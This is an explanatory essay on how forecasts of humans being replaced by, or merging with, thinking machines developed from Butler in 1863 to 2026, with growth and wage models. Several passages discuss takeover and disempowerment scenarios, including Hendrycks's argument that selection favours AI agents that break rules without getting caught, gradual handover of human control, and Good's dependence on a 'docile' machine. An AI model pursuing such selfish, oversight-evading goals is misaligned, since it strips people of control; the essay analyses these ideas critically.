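# Will AI make people obsolete, or will people merge with machines? How predictions have changed from 1863 to 2026

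## Two expectations about people and thinking machines

Since the 1860s, writers on thinking machines have tended to expect one of two futures for people. The replacement view is that machines will surpass people and take their place, while the merger view is that people will join with machines closely enough to share their abilities. The English novelist Samuel Butler published a version of each long before electronic computers existed, and both still have prominent defenders in 2026.

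Both views depend on a machine that outdoes people at thinking. The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers, 2010). Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The usual word for the machine is now superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes "far" to mean at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above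 a mouse. "Singularity" is a looser word. The novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for a merger of human and machine intelligence.

Most of the present argument is about two existing technologies. A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns to predict text. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word news story is roughly 1,000 tokens. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain with a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it.

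### Three senses of obsolescence

People could become obsolete economically, cognitively or as a species, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

In the economic sense, people become obsolete when employers stop paying for human work. John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, opened a book on automation by declaring human obsolescence imminent. He then told the FUTURES Podcast, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, that he meant people would become less useful for making changes in the world, not that they would die out. One of his examples is farming, which employed over half of workers in most European countries a century ago and employs under 5% now. People who left the farms found other work, but Danaher doubts that this will keep happening, because it takes 20 to 30 years to bring a person into the workforce and developers may train machines for the new tasks sooner.

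Even so, a machine that can do every job need not push wages to zero. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can replicate all human work at some finite cost. Suppose that replicating an hour of a nurse's work takes 5 units of computing, and that a unit of computing yields $10 of output elsewhere. Employing the nurse frees those 5 units, so her hour is worth $50, and competing employers will pay her that. Her wage then stays tied to the computing she saves while the stock of computing keeps growing. In the simplest case, total output is

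Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). When Q equals H the share is a half, when Q is 99 times H it is 1%, and as Q grows without limit it goes to zero. Restrepo still has average wages ending up higher than before such machines existed. That depends on markets paying everyone their marginal contribution, and an average can hide a lot of people who lose. But "nobody pays for human work" and "human work is a negligible part of the economy" are different predictions, and his model supports only the latter.

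*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects to the whole economic framing, in which a fall in people's wages means a fall in their worth. It argues that care, friendship, parenting and moral judgement can stay valuable when nobody pays for them, and even when machines can imitate some of what they produce.

People are obsolete in the cognitive sense if machines think better than they do. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, claimed in November 2026 that the remaining gaps are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, no longer intelligence. The day before that post, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of the company's language model Claude. Mathematicians are still checking it. A valid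 proof would be strong evidence of machines' mathematical ability but weaker evidence of their other abilities. Chalmers notes that a measure of intelligence might track calculating ability quite well but wisdom rather badly, so machines could surpass people in one long before the other.

The evolutionary sense, in which machines succeed people as the dominant kind, is the oldest and most drastic. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, some retention of traits between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. Companies already copy AI designs that work and drop those that don't. A human generation takes decades, while several AI generations might fit into minutes. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish agents, because an agent told not to get caught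 breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The scenario is speculative, as he says, but it describes how people could lose their position without anyone having wanted that.

### The replacement view in four premises

Spelled out, the case for replacement runs as follows.

1. Machine ability grows much faster than human ability.
2. Nothing stops that growth at the human level.
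3. Machines can take in far more information than a person can.
4. Whoever is less able loses influence.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that machines will think better than people. Premise 3 implies that people cannot catch up by studying harder. Premise 4 links this gap in ability to people losing their place. Without it, people might live with superior machines much as ministers work with civil servants who are cleverer than they are.

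The first premise usually rests on exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Suppose people have an ability of 1,000 units, and a machine starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. After five years the machine has 32 units, about 3% of the human level. It has 512 units after nine years, 1,024 after ten and 2,048 after eleven, so most of the catching up happens in the last two years before it passes people. If better schooling adds 10 units a year to people's ability, it delays the crossing by less than two months.

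Growth can be steeper than that once machines do the designing. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which designers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. Machine designers that start at human speed take two years for the first doubling. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it, which Chalmers says it doesn't. Doubling speed is also not the same as doubling ability, and Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought software was the bottleneck.

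Chalmers finds little reason in premise 2 for growth in machine intelligence to stop at the human level. It would stop there only if people were at or near the maximum possible intelligence, or if their ability to build minds ran out exactly when they matched their own. He thinks the argument is weaker above that level, because an intelligence explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. If every 10% gain leads to another 10%, intelligence grows almost elevenfold in 25 generations. If the first 10% gain leads to gains of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Diminishing returns could therefore prevent superintelligence but leave machines somewhat ahead of people.

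Premise 3 is the easiest to accept. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about 320 tokens a minute, and practice will not raise that a thousandfold, whereas a developer can give a machine more computers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the computers in the economy, rising to perhaps 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. Eight billion brains at the low estimate come to 8 × 10²⁵, so on these figures humanity as a whole still has more computing power than its machines, but that does little for any one person, whose brain will not grow.

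The main dispute is over premise 4. Hendrycks describes how it could come true in small steps. A company lets an AI system produce advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without trouble, the managers stop checking its work, then give it an open-ended brief, and later a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do the same lose out to their competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this to society as a whole, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they run on human labour and thought, and that people gradually lose influence as machines replace both, without a takeover or a single breakthrough.

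*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. That assumption looks weak, because chip factories, power grids and research budgets depend on the same institutions that are supposed to be failing people, and a society in that condition might not keep them running. Less able people can also govern abler ones, as shareholders and voters regularly do. Nobody has evidence on whether this would still hold if the gap were as wide as the one between a person and a mouse.

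### Three degrees of merger

Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Danaher sees more promise in a form of isolation, retreating to virtual worlds, than in becoming cyborgs to stay relevant in this one. In most forms of the merger view, machines will pass the present human level, but human ability can rise too. Premise 1 assumes instead that human ability must stay roughly where it is while machine ability climbs. Forms of the merger view differ in how much of the person has to change.

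The mildest degree of merging is the habitual use of tools. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that people are natural-born cyborgs, who have always thought with the help of things they made. On this account, somebody using a phone to find their way around a city already forms a single system with it. Danaher, on the FUTURES Podcast, called the difference between this and a literal fusion of body and machine one of degree. If person and phone count together, human ability rises whenever the phone improves. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) makes a related proposal, that people and AI systems do research together so that both get better. But tool use does nothing about premise 3, since the user reads no faster than before, and it may make premise 4 worse. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) favours deliberate integration but lists deskilling and the transfer of judgement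 to the machine among its most serious failures. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reports the same everyday reliance as a route to disempowerment, so at this degree it can be hard to tell the two futures apart.

Joining a device to the nervous system goes further and directly addresses premise 3. A faster connection between brain and computer would let a person take in directly the information that now has to pass through the eyes and ears. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, where they pick up his neurons' electrical signals and let him move a cursor by thinking about it. The implant restores an ability he had lost, but Ámbito,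 in *Humanos e Inteligencia Artificial*, notes that current devices remain far from raising the intelligence of a healthy person, which the merger view requires.

If the person with 1,000 units in the doubling example adds the machine's units to their own, the pair has 2,024 units at year ten, against 1,024 for the machine alone. At year twenty it has 1,049,576 against 1,048,576, and the human part is about a tenth of one per cent of the total. The joined person keeps up, but the human share shrinks, as labour's share does in Restrepo's equation. To avoid this, the human part would have to multiply what the machine can do, or grow along with it. Chalmers doubts that the human part can grow for long while it stays biological, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture also sets limits.

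The third degree is therefore to copy a mind into a computer, which is usually called uploading. Chalmers describes several ways to do this. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and run the result as a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons remained. Nondestructive uploading would scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it, which no existing scanner can do. An uploaded person would not be limited by the speed of biological tissue, so premises 1 and 3 would no longer apply to them.

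Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as people surviving. Some theorists hold that consciousness requires biology. If so, an upload has no experiences and the original person is gone. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends more on organisation than on material, so an upload could be conscious, but he treats whether it would be the same person as a further question. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Émile Torres argues that uploaded minds would differ so much from us that they would form a new species. If Torres is right, a complete merger would itself make people obsolete in the evolutionary sense, though our successors would keep our memories.

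### Fear and integration in the same author

The same person often holds both views, treating the fear of obsolescence as a reason to integrate with machines. I. J. Good thought that humanity needed the ultraintelligent machine to survive and that it would leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, expected people either to merge with machines or to fade out after starting them up. *AI as IA* (2025) argues that a greater risk of obsolescence strengthens the case for fusing with machines instead of merely using them, though technical obstacles leave ordinary tools as the realistic option for some time.

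That complicates the common claim that opinion has moved from fear of runaway machine intelligence towards human-machine integration. A person can come to favour or expect integration and still fear runaway machines. The news of late 2026 is also mixed. In September Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company working on a brain-computer interface that would need no surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). In November Wang warned against a "handover" of society to AI (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*), and a member of Congress responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). One could select items like these to suggest a trend in either direction. Showing a real shift would require comparable groups answering the same question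 in different years, or named people whose statements on the record changed.

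## 1863–1965: machines as successors or as extensions of the body

Samuel Butler seems to be the first person on record to move from fearing machines to embracing them. In June 1863 he predicted that machines would rule people, and in July 1865 he called that prediction a mistake. He published both views in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he had gone to farm sheep after Cambridge. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out in 1859, and Butler was working out what natural selection might mean for the things people make.

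### Butler's two articles

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler predicted that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race." He argued that machines were developing much faster than plants and animals, having gone from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern in comparatively little time. Machines do not breed, so in place of natural selection he substituted selection by usefulness, with people keeping and improving the machines that served them and dropping the rest. The pocket watch had descended in this way from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Engineers also kept adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for people.

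Butler argued that machines would become people's masters, even though selecting them for their usefulness should produce good servants. He reasoned that somebody wants each improvement, and that each one leaves more people feeding, repairing and minding machinery. This doesn't require the machines to have any ambition, and Butler said explicitly that they would have none. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about companies handing over their decisions to AI one at a time. But a stoker who tends an engine all day works for the engine's owner, and much of what Butler took for the power of machines over people was the power of employers.

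Butler expected people to live comfortably under the machines, to whom they would be what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people well because they depended on them for fuel, repairs and, above all, reproduction. But Butler saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. He gave no reason why the machines should look after anyone after that.

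Butler's letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The argument is clever, but it proves only that people depend on machines, just as a town can depend on its water pipes without being ruled by them.

The second article, *Lucubratio Ebria* in The Press, presents its argument as a kind of dream after a late glass of whisky. Butler argued that other animals get their limbs through chance and long ages of selection, but the first ape to carry a stick added a limb on purpose, and its descendants kept adding them. Their minds grew because more limbs gave them more to work on. Butler called these additions "extra-corporaneous limbs" and their owner a "vertebrate machinate mammal". An umbrella is one such limb, a pocket-book holds part of a man's memory,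 and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". He concluded that it was an error "to consider the machines as identities" and to expect them to overtake people, because their power already belongs to people.

Because these limbs cost money, Butler argued that the rich were more highly organised creatures than the poor. A rich man could attach part of a P&O steamer to himself and go from New Zealand to England whenever he liked, while a poor man could go only as far as his legs would carry him. Butler proposed measuring a man by the horsepower he could afford to set in motion, and by that measure he considered the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He concluded that the main varieties of mankind were now the rich and the poor rather than the races. He admitted that some of this was open to question and added that "more highly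 organised" did not mean better.

In this early version of the merger view, the people who keep up with machines are those who can pay for them. A machine is also easier to lose than an arm, because a man who owns a thousand horsepower can quickly lose nearly all of it if he goes bankrupt.

Butler's evidence that people stop advancing when they stop inventing was ordinary colonial prejudice about the Chinese and "savage tribes". A larger problem is that his 1865 article does not deal with the self-acting power of machines that had worried him in 1863. A spade does nothing until somebody picks it up, but Butler's most fully equipped gentleman also owns a carriage, two horses and a coachman. The coachman has a mind of his own and counts as a limb only because he takes orders. Whether a thinking machine would count as a limb or a successor seems to depend on whether it, too, keeps taking orders.

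The two articles don't establish that Butler changed his mind. In the 1865 piece, he attributed the earlier view to "a previous correspondent" without mentioning that he was that correspondent. That same autumn he told Darwin, in a letter printed in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), that he had "assumed another character" for part of an earlier dispute in The Press. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree about whether the 1863 letter was meant to support Darwin or to criticise him.

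In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler went from integration back to the fear he had started with nine years earlier. Machines in the novel prey on people's preference for material over spiritual interests, with the market paying for each step. Butler also answered the objection that no machine makes a copy of itself. Clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bees to reproduce, and machines could likewise reproduce as a group, with some kinds making others. In 1865 he had said that machines made people more unequal, but the novel adds the opposite worry to the limb theory, that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that selection would stop working on the body and the body would waste away.

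Others had similar ideas, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In about 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a machine that could learn. When two of its wheels turned together, it would join them with a belt, which would tighten with each repetition until turning one wheel turned the other. He supposed that such machines might also make others like themselves, with small variations on which natural selection could act. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot wrote of machines that would first put the less skilled out of work and eventually make even the cleverest people redundant. Butler suspected her of copying *Erewhon*.

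### Turing on machines that do not die

The mathematician Alan Turing read *Erewhon* as a young man and was fond of it. He returned to it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel.

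Turing did not explain why either reason matters. A person who studies for 20 years and works for 40 has spent a third of that time learning what others already knew, and the next person has to start again from nothing. A machine that does not die has to be educated only once. Conversation matters because a machine that learns only from people can keep learning quickly only while they have something to teach it, but machines that converse can teach each other beyond that point. This works best where answers can be checked, as in chess or mathematics, because otherwise the machines might confirm each other's mistakes.

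Turing also had a better explanation than Butler for why machines might develop quickly. In a 1950 paper, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to heredity, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He called survival of the fittest a slow way of measuring advantages and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to work faster.

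The weak point in the talk is the word "therefore". Thinking better than people does not by itself put machines in charge, and Turing did not explain how they would take control. In another BBC talk that year, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by switching off the power "at strategic moments", but said that as a species we should still feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

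He did expect intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought they would probably be wrong, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. This reassurance is rather bleak, since scholars would be working as the machines' students. Four years earlier, he had said more bluntly in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who planned a computer's work were liable to be replaced as soon as any of their techniques became routine.

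It is hard to say how far Turing was joking, but the two reasons he gave are serious enough either way. He had told The Times in 1949 that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine, and Jack Copeland, who edited the 1951 talk for publication, described its vision of a takeover as "comic-strip stuff".

### Partnership, with an end date

Nine years later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a third arrangement, in which people and machines would think together as partners. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from biology. The fig tree depends on one species of insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree, so each needs the other. Licklider wanted human brains and computers "coupled together very tightly" through shared displays and quick conversation, not surgery.

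Licklider distinguished symbiosis, in which both sides would contribute something to the thinking, from two kinds of system that already existed. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after an earlier writer, machines lengthen the arm or sharpen the eye and the person does all the directing, as in Butler's theory of 1865. In the second, engineers have tried to automate a task completely and failed, so people do the parts that the machine cannot. Licklider suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", a name that would fit the world of Butler's first letter quite well.

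Licklider's evidence that this was worth having came from observing himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed that he was choosing problems according to how much clerical work they involved, to an extent that embarrassed him. The study had limits. At first his main activity was keeping records for it, and he admitted that one person was a very small sample.

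Taken at face value, though, his figure gives an estimate of how much a partnership could speed up research. If 85% of the work is clerical and a computer does that part ten times faster, a job that took 100 hours takes 8.5 hours of computing and 15 hours of thought. The total is 23.5 hours, a little over four times as fast. Even if the computer does its part instantly, the job still takes 15 hours, so the pair can work at most 6.7 times as fast unless the machine takes over some of the remaining 15%. The estimate leaves out the better problems a researcher might choose once the clerical work took less time, which may have been the greater benefit.

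Licklider kept that 15% for people. They would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, decide what counts as a good answer and judge what the computer produced. They would also handle events that are each very unlikely but together common enough to matter. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It could also evaluate simple courses of action statistically and do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

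Much of the article explains why people could not yet work with computers this way. Computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share each machine. Nothing on the market was as convenient for exchanging ideas as a pencil and pad. Programmers also had to specify every step for a computer, whereas people tell one another what they want and leave the steps open. Licklider thought company presidents would have computers only as a hobby, but he expected generals to need computers that understood speech, because they could not leave their work to learn to type.

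Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. He chose not to argue with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, so the partnership could end anywhere between 1975 and 2465. The range is so wide that it could hardly be wrong, but it shows that the best-known early advocate of partnership did not claim it would keep people permanently in the lead. Researchers have since tested, mostly in the last twenty years, whether people still add anything to the machine's work.

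Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked at a psychiatric hospital in New York State, coined the word "cyborg" the same year in an article on space travel. They suggested altering astronauts to suit space so that they would not have to carry the earth's environment with them. Their working example was a laboratory rat with a small pump under its skin that released chemicals at a steady rate. Such devices would regulate the body automatically, leaving the astronaut free to explore and think. This joins machine and body much more closely than Butler's umbrella does, but it adds nothing to the intellect, so a cyborg of this kind would have been no better able than anyone else to compete with Turing's machines.

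In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect". He treated a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as a single unit, and wanted to improve all of these at once. To show how much tools affect thought, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. Writing became slow and clumsy, and he argued that if all writing were like that, people would compose and think differently. He also wanted the researchers who built the new tools to be the first to use them, so that they could build better ones. I. J. Good was then describing a similar self-improving loop for machines, but in Engelbart's loop a person has to learn each new tool before the next round of improvement can start.

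### Good's argument step by step

Good also expected the partnership to be temporary. In the paper he drafted in 1963, revised in 1964 and published in 1965, he wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. In chess, for example, the computer would supply speed and accuracy, and the player would supply imagination. After that period he expected an intelligence explosion, and his argument for it has three steps.

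1. A machine that outdoes people at design can design a better machine than itself.
2. Its successors can do the same, again and again, until people are far behind.
3. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step of Good's argument is fairly sound. People designed the first machine, so a machine that far surpasses them at design should be able to design a better one. It might still need a factory, and building one is not an intellectual activity and can take years. The second step, which repeats the first indefinitely, doesn't follow from the definition alone. Each machine has to be enough of an improvement to make the next improvement possible, and the improvements have to come quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he offered no calculation.

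The proviso in the third step is circular as it stands, because people who rely on the machine to explain how to control it need it to be under control already. In Butler's account people were safe for as long as the machines needed them, and in Turing's they could at least turn off the power, but in Good's they depend entirely on the machine's docility. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world, Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain", and raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

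The argument also depends on having a first machine to start from. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would take a lot more money, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. In the later paper he used the same idea against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no need to build a machine as clever as a man, because there was an easier and well-known way of making human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomic, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would then buy an ultraintelligent one.

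### How fast would the explosion be?

Good had no growth law, but a simple one shows what his second step needs:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is the machine's intelligence, scaled so that the first ultraintelligent machine has I = 1, and dI/dt is how fast it is improving. The constant c is the initial rate of improvement. The exponent r sets how much extra intelligence speeds up further improvement. If r = 0, extra intelligence has no effect on the rate. Doubling the machine's intelligence doubles the rate if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2.

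In a simple model, r depends on how quickly machines get better at design and how quickly the design problems get harder. Suppose a machine's rate of design work is proportional to its intelligence, I, and the work needed for each further unit of intelligence grows as I^b. Then r = 1 − b. If every unit takes the same work, b is 0 and r is 1. If later units take more work, as they do in most kinds of research, r is below 1. For r to be above 1, later units must take less work, or a machine with twice the intelligence must work more than twice as fast.

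Starting from I = 1, the solution for r = 1 is I = e^(ct), which is ordinary exponential growth. For other values of r it is

I = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is below 1, this keeps rising, but more slowly than any exponential. When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and I becomes infinite at time 1/((r − 1)c).

If r = 2 and c = 0.1, the first machine is improving at 10% a year and the formula reduces to I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Intelligence doubles after 5 years, again 2.5 years later, and again 1.25 years after that. It reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after about nine years and eleven months, and becomes infinite at year ten. This is Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something outside the equation, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, would have to interrupt the process first.

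The same starting speed gives very different futures for other values of r:

| r | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |

All three rows reach 100, so people fall far behind in every case if their own intelligence stays the same. The replacement view therefore does not strictly need an explosion. The value of r determines how long people have to respond, and 180 years is long enough for several generations to change their laws, their schools or possibly their brains. In the last row, most of the change comes in the final year.

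It would also be hard to tell early on which row applied. After one year the machine would have improved by 10.3%, 10.5% or 11.1%, and an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell these apart. By the time the difference was clear, the machine in the r = 2 case would already have improved substantially. Estimating r requires evidence about research itself, which AI developers had little of until the 2020s.

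If, as Good suggested, doubling the budget turns an ordinary mind into an ultraintelligent one, intelligence near the human level is cheap to add, which would favour a high value of r. But he called this jump only "fairly probable", and even if he was right about it, the next steps could be harder. In a note to the 1962 essay, he considered whether a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as companies and countries sometimes do, but he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he wrote, the main hope for an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women.

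In the same essay, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a definition that is often left out. This is a much weaker condition than infinite growth. With r at only 0.5 but a starting speed (c) a hundred times higher, intelligence reaches 100 in under two years, which anyone would call explosive. Good therefore needed either a high r or a very high c, and he established neither. Decades later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking, but he still titled his final section "An Open Problem".

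### What became of the forecast

Good's dates were wrong. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978 for the whole development, "for what it is worth". In the later, longer paper he said only that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good predicted the machine's design much better than its date. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with a huge number of parts working in parallel, that would be fluent in ordinary language and trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement. Apart from his suggestion of linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, this is a fair description of the language models of the 2020s. Few researchers favored this approach in 1965. The missed date is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is not evidence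 against the intelligence explosion, which he predicted would happen only after someone had built one.

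## 1988–2000: forecasts from the growth of computing power

Good had guessed when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, instead calculated a date in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing a human brain does and worked out that a personal computer would do as much in about 2030. This gave the replacement view a date, and anyone could check progress towards it by looking up computer prices.

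### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started his three-step estimate with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did similar work.

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
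2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and got 10¹³. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both figures assume that someone has written very efficient programs that reproduce what whole groups of neurons do together. Simulating each neuron would probably take more computing power.

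Moravec checked the result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so closely matched. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

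Moravec set the price of an artificial brain at about $1,000 because he thought no one would ever use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) mentions a $1,600 laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS, it would have to become 200,000 times faster, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. The table gives the year in which a laptop at that price would match a brain.

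| Doubling time | If a brain does 10¹³ a second | If it does 10¹⁴ | If it does 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2028 | 2035 | 2048 |

The highest figure comes from Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 article in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), as did the economist Robin Hanson. Sandberg doubted that a flat, specialised tissue like the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He counted about 10⁸ columns of neurons in the cortex, each connected to about 1% of the others, for a total of 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, that makes 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec replied that counting signals measures the brain's activity, not the useful computation it produces.

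A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 10 to 20 years, because ten doublings are about a thousandfold increase. Moravec expected home computers to have enough power before 2030, near the middle of the dates in the table. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used similar estimates to argue for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

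The hardware forecast has held up well. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. In 2004, Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had passed that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In January 2025, Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for a human brain.

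That comparison overstates the card's power. The card reaches its peak speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, whereas Moravec took his MIPS figures from tests of ordinary programs. He also thought a brain would need about 100 trillion bytes of memory, one for each synapse, and the card has 32 billion, about 3,000 times too few. By the estimates that Restrepo cites, the card is 100 to 10,000 times too slow.

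Moravec's earlier forecasts were much less accurate. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could produce a machine with the power of a brain in about ten years. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he described a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Those forecasts depended on a government paying for the machine, and none did. The later ones depended only on ordinary customers continuing to buy faster computers, which was a much safer assumption.

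He also expected human-level machine intelligence to come later than the hardware it needed. The 1999 article predicts that robots will begin to rival human intelligence in 2050, at least 20 years after home computers become powerful enough to run such a robot.

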